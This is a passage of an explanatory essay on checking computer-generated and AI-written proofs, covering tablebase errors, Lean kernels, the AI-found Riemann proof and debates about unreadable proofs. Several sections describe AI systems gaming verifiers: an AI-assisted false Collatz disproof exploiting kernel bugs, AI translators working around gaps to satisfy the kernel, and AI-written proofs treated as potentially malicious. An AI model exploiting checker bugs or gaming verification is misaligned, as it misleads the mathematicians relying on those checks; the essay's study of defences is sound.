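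Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, was among the researchers who wanted to turn such tables into knowledge that people could use. EG mentions a related goal, an "expert system" that would play as well as the table without containing it. The multiple-of-four rule does this for the counter game. For chess, the results have been more modest. John Nunn, a grandmaster, used tablebases to write three books, on rook, minor-piece and pawnless endings. He also pointed out that a queen with pawns on the g- and h-files against a queen is usually a draw if the defending king is well placed. This is easy to remember, but a player still has to calculate, because the rule holds only "usually" and doesn't define "well placed".

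Smaller tables are easier to summarise. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) turned two-piece tables for a Chinese board game into decision trees, which give a position's result through a series of questions. The trees showed that parity (whether a number is odd or even) matters a great deal. They also revealed a rule with no exceptions, that two-piece endings with equal material are never drawn. Nobody had done the same for endings with more pieces, where a tree might need so many questions that it would be no easier to understand than the table.

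So a player can get perfect predictions from a chess table and still have little explanation for them. A seven-piece table also gives no result for a ten-piece position until captures have reduced it to seven, whereas concepts like those researchers extracted from AlphaZero might carry over to new positions.

### Errors in perfect tables

The method gives perfect results only if a program carries it out correctly, and some programs have not. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* lists the known errors. In endings where no win takes longer than one move, such as bishop against knight, a program called FEG at first overlooked positions that were already checkmate. The bug affected seven four-piece and 35 five-piece tables, then spread to many of the six-piece tables that Bourzutschky was building before he noticed it.

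This is the same kind of failure as the wrong entry for four counters. Errors in the smaller tables carried over into the larger ones, whose entries could still agree with one another. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers, warned that a check confined to one ending will miss such errors. A check has to follow captures into the smaller tables to find them.

It also matters whether the checking program was written independently. Eugene Nalimov, whose tables many players used, ran a separate check on each table and found some faulty ones. But the checking program shared 80% of its code with the program that built the tables, so a bug in the shared code could go undetected. Comparing tables from unrelated programs is a better test. Schaeffer's team did this for the game of checkers and found errors in both sets. Nalimov's chess tables passed a similar test. For every ending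 with up to five pieces, they contained exactly as many mutual zugzwangs (positions in which neither side wants to be the one to move) as Christoph Wirth's tables. However, Hurd and Haworth report that some of Wirth's distances were one half-move too long. The zugzwang counts could not reveal this because they depend on who wins, not on how fast.

De Man's comparison was more detailed. For four knights against two rooks, the statistics from his new program matched Bourzutschky's exactly, except that he counted in half-moves. Readers then noticed that one of his longest wins began from an impossible position, with two knights giving check at once. He replied that he had kept such positions on purpose, because removing them would have made the two sets of statistics harder to compare. Two people writing separate programs are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, though they could both misread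 the same rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) takes the same precaution with the tables it uses to test a neural network. It builds them from scratch, so they share no code or data with the network, and compares them with two outside calculations.

People can also misread a correct table. Thompson's tables covered only positions with Black to move, so the distances they gave for White were one lower than readers would expect. This nearly caused a whole series of off-by-one errors in the second edition of Nunn's *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*. A table that contains errors can still be useful, as a Soviet table for queen and pawn against queen was when it helped the grandmaster David Bronstein win an adjourned game in 1975.

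The strongest check so far covers only small tables. Hurd translated the laws of chess, except those for pawns and castling, into about 60 formal definitions. Hurd then used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the tables for four-piece endings without pawns follow from these definitions. The results agreed with Nalimov's. The proof doesn't show that the definitions match the rulebook, so a person still has to compare them.

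## How can a proof of 17 million lines be checked?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is a certificate, like Cole's factors or the distances in a tablebase. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code that a program can check step by step. Reading it once, at five seconds a line and eight hours a day, would take a person about twelve working years. Computers finished the main checks within a day. People still had to make sure that the theorem stated in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking programs are trustworthy.

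### Statements, proofs and kernels

A *formal proof* spells out every step so fully that a program can check it against fixed rules. People and AI models write formal proofs in a *proof assistant*. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

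The *kernel* is the part of a proof assistant that decides whether each step of a proof is valid. Suppose the library contains theorem A: for every whole number n, if n is even, then n² is even. To prove that 6² is even, someone applies A to the number 6, then applies the result to B, an earlier proof that 6 is even. The kernel substitutes 6 for n in theorem A and gets "if 6 is even, then 6² is even". It then checks that B proves exactly "6 is even", and accepts the conclusion. If B proved that 8 is even, the kernel would reject the proof, even though 6² is even.

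Few people write out such steps themselves. They give short commands to programs called tactics, which work out the steps. The kernel checks the finished steps wherever they came from, so as long as the kernel is correct, a bug in a tactic or nonsense from an AI model won't get a false theorem accepted.

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days.

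### Four tests of the Riemann proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any formal proof: does the formal statement match the intended one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through all four for Alpöge's proof.

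The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, whose zeros (the inputs for which it gives 0) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½. The definition in Mathlib amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then Re(s) = ½

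A reader has to check details here. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula has n + 1 where a textbook might have n. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so the definition excludes 1 in case the value supplied there causes trouble. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, points out that very little else needs reading, because two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only prove it.

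To compile the code, Lean works out all the steps and passes them to the kernel. This is hard with very long proofs. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could not vouch for any of the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also kept the code in a sandbox, sealed off from his other files, because AI-written code could in theory delete them. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof without errors.

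The third test checks whether the code proves the theorem people care about. Even if Mathlib's definition is correct, the code could prove something else under a similar name. The community wrote a file that states the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement.

A proof can also pass a check by assuming too much, so checkers ask Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, gives an example of a false proof that this list exposes. Lean had two ways of cutting a piece out of a text, a logical definition and a compiled program. If the piece started at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the program returned the whole original.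 Combining the two gives a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor marked this proof as correct, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The version of Lean used for Alpöge's proof still had this flaw, but the absence of a fourth axiom shows that his proof didn't rely on compiled code.

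For the last test, Lean exports the finished steps to a plain data file, which other programs can read without running any of the original code. Any malicious code in the original then has no way to interfere with them. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland put this file online. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results as they stood at 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement:

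| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the source | no errors in 175,187 modules (files) |
| Compare Mathlib with the official version | 8,322 files identical |
| List the axioms | only Lean's three standard ones |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | all 175,187 accepted |
| nanoda, a kernel written in Rust | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a kernel written in Lean | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
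| lean4lean, another kernel written in Lean | all 175,187 accepted, five after a higher step limit |

The exported file is 61.6 gigabytes, and Lean's official kernel was still checking it that evening. Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. By the next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted it.

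Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves exactly the same statements and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Anyone who doubts the long proof can now check the short one instead.

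### Proving the wrong statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the first test because Mathlib already had every definition it needed. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguish translating a statement so that it keeps the mathematician's meaning from finding a proof of it, two tasks that people tend to confuse. A kernel can check the proof, but it can't check whether the translation keeps that meaning.

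Buzzard gives a short example of a bad translation. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version replaces the positive whole numbers with Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would stop anyone who tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrected the mistake about zeros but accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4. The result would follow from Fermat's own argument for n = 4. The kernel would accept the proof, and its output would not show that most of the theorem was missing.

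Such mistakes can be hard to see when the statement is long. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. These include definitions of the *sporadic groups*, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. As of November, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

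A successful proof is itself evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of one of the sporadic groups were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. But an error that made the list too long could survive, unless the theorem also includes the claim that everything on the list is a simple group. People still need to read the 5,600 lines, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

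Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of what a paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

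### What a formal proof says about the written one

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without checking the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at x = 0 where the original expression equals 1, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the theorem was verified even though the written proof was wrong.

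Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a formal one in Lean. In one lemma, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The two proofs also use different methods to bound a term involving pressure, and they get different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, but they don't say that the written proof is wrong.

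They attribute the mismatch to how AI systems produce these translations. The system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof has a gap, the easiest way to get the code accepted may be to work around the gap, and nothing in the procedure rewards staying close to the original.

This is a good reason to keep reviewing written proofs. It matters less for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge released the formal proof as the proof itself, with no detailed written version for it to confirm. But the warning applies to explanations that people write afterwards. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and explicitly leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, so the kernels' check of the Lean code cannot show that the guide is right.

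Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible to automate in general. They imagine a textbook that defines a number as the least n for which a certain equation has no solution. If every n has a solution, the number does not exist, and any further statement about it is meaningless. The equation x + y = n, for instance, always has the solution x = n, y = 0. But Lean's usual operation for "the least element" returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean will accept statements about the missing number. A faithful translator would have to detect that the number does not exist. A result related to Hilbert's tenth problem implies that no program can do that for every equation, even with help from a machine that could tell which programs eventually stop.

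The theorem rules out a translator that settles every possible case, but not one that translates ordinary mathematics correctly and declines when it is unsure. The practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been done, but Jack McCarthy, who went through that book, could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean's users found the faults quickly, which suggests that for now people should read the statements themselves.

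### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the fault lay in Lean. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after the bug was reported.

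Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. It involved definitions that refer to themselves inside another definition, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites these in a simpler form before checking them. If that other definition had a parameter it never used, the rewriting dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a proof of anything.

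Nanoda did check that place, but it had a different bug. When an expression extracted one part of a larger object, such as the first number of a pair, nanoda did not verify that the expression named the right type of object. Kumar's proof contained an expression that named the wrong type, in the place Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, but Kumar had used an older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

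Two checkers protect well against accidental errors, since unrelated bugs will rarely let the same bad step through. They protect less well against a producer that can run both in advance and keep changing the proof until both accept it. According to a Lean release note (2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator, the tool Lean recommends for suspicious proofs. So it also matters who wrote the proof, and Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. This is a precaution, as Breitner, a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

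### Are independent checkers worth the trouble?

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, drew a harsher conclusion in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Independent checkers need the complete proof to be stored, which takes a great deal of memory. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, don't store proofs. Their programming language allows only the kernel to create a theorem, so the kernel checks each step as it happens and can then discard it. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

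He also objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do. In HOL Light and similar systems, the kernel contains a few simple principles, and developers use them to build recursive definitions outside the kernel. A mistake in that construction produces an error message and cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles such definitions itself, including the nested ones behind the Collatz bug.

De Moura replied to the first point that the false proof had needed two separate bugs, so the second checker had made cheating harder, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. An AI system that specialises in security then found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda would have rejected proofs that exploited any of them. Lean's release notes also describe bugs that survive the export to a data file "unless external checkers like nanoda are used as well". This evidence largely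 answers Paulson's challenge, but the AI found those bugs by looking for them, and nobody has described a false theorem that people believed until a second checker rejected it.

Unlike HOL Light's approach, exporting the proof also let Sutherland publish a file that strangers checked with programs they had written themselves, without trusting Lean's kernel or running Alpöge's code. That seems to justify a 61.6-gigabyte file for a proof that nobody can read. Paulson's point about the computing resources required will matter more as proofs grow. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, people are proposing libraries of over a billion, and de Moura concedes that the present way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

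Lean's developers now partly agree with him about the size of the kernel. Breitner considers the theory behind nested definitions sound, but admits that the code for them involves some messy bookkeeping, where bugs are more likely. A project is under way to simplify the logic that every Lean kernel has to implement.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Adding checkers makes it less likely that they all share a hole, but it can't rule one out. Breitner therefore wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. An existing project, lean4lean, had the same aim, but its proof was still unfinished that summer, and its code for nested definitions followed the official kernel so closely that it had the same bug. (Agreement between those two therefore counts for less, as with Nalimov's tablebase checker.)

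Breitner's first attempt, begun on 30 July with Claude, was a program that would justify every step it took within a simpler system based on set theory. It could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, has one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, according to this proof, whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are mathematical sets that behave exactly as they require. No sets satisfy a false statement such as 0 = 1, so con-leche can't accept such a statement. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

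That proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, and a bug in Lean's compiler could change what the program does. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust as con-ron, and then proved that con-ron follows the same checking method. A compiler bug could let a false proof past both programs only if it existed in two unrelated compilers.

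### What people still have to trust

Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The assumption is slightly stronger than the usual axioms, known as ZFC. Lean's logic is exactly as safe as ZFC together with infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations of set theory. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer match. For any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can prove it if and only if that extended set theory can. (Their title echoes a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who also built the chess endgame tables, on how a compiler can hide malicious code that appears nowhere in a program's source.)

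For the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough for Lean's logic to be consistent. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a computer could test for each whole number in turn. If it were false, some finite calculation would show it, and Lean can prove the result of any finite calculation. Lean's logic could therefore prove a false Riemann hypothesis only if it could also prove the opposite. Such a contradiction in set theory would be a much bigger discovery than an error in one proof.

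Hardware faults are a smaller worry. A faulty memory chip could in principle make a checker accept a proof it should reject, but dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof on their own machines and got the same exported file. A random fault would not have affected all of them identically. A design flaw in a widely used processor might have, but it would also have to affect several differently written checkers at just the right step.

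The harder problem is that AI was involved at every stage. Claude found the proof. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude also wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is consistent. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a version of Claude that operates a computer. Con-leche's own proof is also written in Lean, and it was checked by the official Lean kernel, which had contained serious bugs that summer. If AI systems did try to get a false theorem accepted, this would be their best opportunity.

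But a false Riemann proof would also have had to get past programs that people had written, including Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which the programmer Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Both are open to inspection, and people had spent a summer using AI specifically to find their bugs. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for repeating the checks. A sceptic whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run them without AI, using the existing kernels or writing a new one.

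## Is a theorem known if no human can read its proof?

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks on the Riemann proof without reading it. Mathematicians first faced this situation in 1976, when a computer carried out part of the proof of the four colour theorem. Philosophers then argued about whether relying on a computer gives ordinary mathematical knowledge or something more like an experimental result.

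### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of this in 1879. The proof was wrong, but mathematicians accepted it for over a decade (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of them. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. If the country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left for it when it is put back, so the map didn't need five colours. Kempe showed that if the country has four neighbours, recolouring part of the map always frees a colour. He thought he had shown the same for five neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's recolouring fails.

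Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken kept Kempe's plan, but used a list of well over a thousand small groups of countries, called configurations, instead of the country with five neighbours. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these configurations. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that such a map could not contain any of them, because one can always colour a smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. *The Four Color Theorem* (Lipton, 2009) describes the proof as one a human can't check.

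### Does a computer turn proof into experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this proof has changed what "proof" means. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof is convincing, surveyable (a mathematician can go through all of it and verify it) and formalisable.
2. Nobody can survey the four colour proof, because no person has gone through the computer's steps.
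3. Mathematicians accept those steps because they have evidence that the computer and its program are reliable, and this evidence comes from experience.
4. So either the theorem is still unproved, or mathematics now includes theorems that rest partly on experiment.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem and concluded that mathematics now included experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they allow "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

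The second premise is hard to deny. Wittgenstein tied surveyability to whether people can recognise and reproduce a proof. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) points out that a surveyable proof need not be short or easy. A computer can rerun the cases in the four colour proof, but no mathematician could realistically read through them all. Tymoczko's critics therefore attacked other parts of the argument.

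Paul Teller rejected the first premise in 1980. He argued that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what a proof is. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. This seems right, since whether a series of steps leads from the axioms to the theorem can't depend on whether anyone lives long enough to read them. But mathematicians still need a reason to believe that no steps are missing, and in this case their reason depends on a machine.

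Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, agreed that the evidence was empirical but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the program follows it, that the person or machine doing the work makes no mistake, and that the reported result is the one obtained. These assumptions apply to pencil and paper too. Someone who multiplies Cole's two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand relies on their own attention and memory, which they know from experience can fail, so if using a computer made the four colour theorem empirical, Cole's 1903 result was empirical too.

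Tyler Burge questioned in 1998 whether depending on a computer makes knowledge of a theorem empirical. People need their eyes to read a proof in a book, but what they see on the page is not what justifies the theorem. Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what appears to come from a rational source unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement can extend to computers. A person could then know a computer-proved theorem *a priori*, or without evidence from experience.

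Burge's condition matters for the Riemann proof, because people did have a reason for doubt. Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A careful person therefore wanted to know which kernels had checked the Riemann proof and who had written them, which is empirical evidence. Tymoczko's conclusion fits this case well, but so does Detlefsen and Luker's point that mathematicians have always depended on such evidence. None of this prevents people from knowing that the theorem is true. (Secco and Pereira (2017) trace the contrast between proof and experiment in this debate back to Wittgenstein, and argue that some of the supposed problems disappear on a Wittgensteinian view.)

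### Human referees reach their limits

People had trouble with the handwritten part of the four colour proof too. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of it in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the original proof, gave up and built a simpler one with 633 configurations, which still needed a computer. Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

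In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. It covered both the configurations and the argument that every smallest counterexample must contain one of them. The proof was still too long for a person to survey, but it was much easier to trust because doubters had to rely only on Coq's kernel and the statement of the theorem, rather than on special-purpose programs and hundreds of pages of work done by hand.

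In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on about three gigabytes of computer files. After four years, a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations, according to Riehl in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*. Hales then led the long effort to produce a formal proof. Because it followed a proof mathematicians already had, it added little to their understanding of the argument, but it gave them a way to resolve the referees' remaining doubt.

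In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a 200-terabyte proof, which is too long for anyone to check by reading. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and a list of the colours is enough to prove this. The proof shows that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, which requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. A program did this by eliminating them in large groups. Other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker that they had proved correct in Coq.

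A reader can see why a particular colouring fails. Both 625² + 7,800² and 5,180² + 5,865² equal 7,825². If 625 and 7,800 are red while 5,180 and 5,865 are blue, neither colour works for 7,825. But this example doesn't explain why every colouring fails, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the search.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

The Riemann proof reopened the old argument. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede hold that experts must be able to understand a proof's ideas and pass them on. They value proofs for giving people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on someone else's word. In practice, mathematicians often trust one another, and their written proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone.

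Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". People who use a theorem often need only for it to be true. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers and proved that it never fails if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's code proves the generalised form too, so Miller's guarantee is now unconditional. Someone who runs the test benefits without knowing anything about the proof.

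Being able to read Kempe's proof also did not protect mathematicians from its mistake. Similarly, in November 2026, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written for human readers and without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof failed because the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The other proof announced that month was correct, although nobody could read it.

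De Toffoli and Duede's point about testimony is also weaker here than it seems, because a sceptic can write a new kernel and run the exported proof through it without taking Anthropic's word or anyone else's. De Toffoli and Duede's best answer is that this sceptic learns only that a program accepted a file. The program's acceptance is a good reason to believe the hypothesis, but it doesn't teach the sceptic any number theory that would help answer further questions about the zeta function, as following an ordinary proof usually does for a mathematician.

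That is a serious loss of understanding, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is unproved. If it did, the same Lean file might not be a proof today but become one next year, when somebody understood it. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that ordinary proofs also need years of public discussion before mathematicians trust them. But that discussion removes doubts about whether the argument works, and checking by the kernels has already removed those doubts for the Riemann proof.

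Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to contribute to knowledge. For example, Appel and Haken built on the ideas in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem after Heawood had refuted it. Arguing over the word "proof" is therefore unhelpful. If the Riemann hypothesis had a verified proof that no human could read, it would be clearer to say that people know the hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why.

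### Knowing that and knowing why

After the announcement, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). A written version did not help much. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000.

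In a 1994 essay on proof and progress, the mathematician William Thurston said that the controversy over the four colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and by that standard a verified proof that nobody understands is at best the beginning of progress.

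Explanations also help mathematicians find new results. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, whose work Enayat discusses, argued in 1999 that proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems that the theorem itself leaves out. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. They would get their answers but lose the ideas that people develop while looking for proofs.

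The Riemann proof gives mathematicians more than PYTHIAGORA would, because they can search it for methods. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to another family of zeta functions, in a result that still assumes three published theorems. This is early evidence that the proof contains ideas that apply to new problems, though hardly anyone can yet say what those ideas are.

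### The Jacobian conjecture: checked first, explained later

A smaller result from July 2026 shows what an explanation can add to a check. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is *locally invertible*, meaning that inputs near that point can be recovered from their outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

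Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. It turns three numbers x, y and z into three others, which we can call a, b and c. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, gives the formulas:

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Put in x = −1, y = 2 and z = 9. Then 1 + xy = −1 and 4 + 3xy = −2, which gives

a = −9 + 8 = −1

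b = 2 − 27 + 24 = −1

c = −2 − 6 + 9 = 1

The input (1/3, −4, 27) also gives (−1, −1, 1), so this output can come from more than one input, and no map can undo the formulas. The determinant, which takes longer to work out, equals −2 everywhere. The conjecture is therefore false for three variables. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a formal check, dated 20 July, in Isabelle, a proof assistant unrelated to Lean.

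None of this explains where the formulas came from. The mathematician Terence Tao addressed that question on 21 July in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. One way to see why the counterexample works uses cubic equations. For any output (a, b, c), write down

cr³ − 2r² + br − 2a = 0

Each root r at which the curve has a non-zero slope m corresponds to exactly one input, with x = 2/m, y = r − m/2 and z = (2x − 3x²y − c)/x³. (If c = 0, the cubic term disappears and one root is missing. In its place there is a single input with x = 0.) For the output (−1, −1, 1), the equation is r³ − 2r² − r + 2 = 0, or (r + 1)(r − 1)(r − 2) = 0:

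| Root r | Slope m | Input (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | (1/3, −4, 27) |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, 2, 9) |
| 2 | 3 | (2/3, 1/2, −9/8) |

An input therefore amounts to a cubic equation together with a choice of one root, and the output gives only the equation. If you change the equation slightly, a root where the cubic has non-zero slope moves slightly and does not split, so near any input you can keep track of the chosen root, which makes the map locally invertible. But most cubics have three different roots (counting complex ones), so most outputs come from three inputs, and the map as a whole has no inverse.

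This explanation lets us answer questions that the original check left open, such as whether every output comes from some input. For the output (4/27, 4/3, 1), the equation is (r − 2/3)³ = 0. The cubic has slope zero at its only root, so no input gives that output. Someone who had only substituted numbers into the formulas would know that the conjecture was false but would have no quick way to find out that this output is never reached.

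### Digesting proofs

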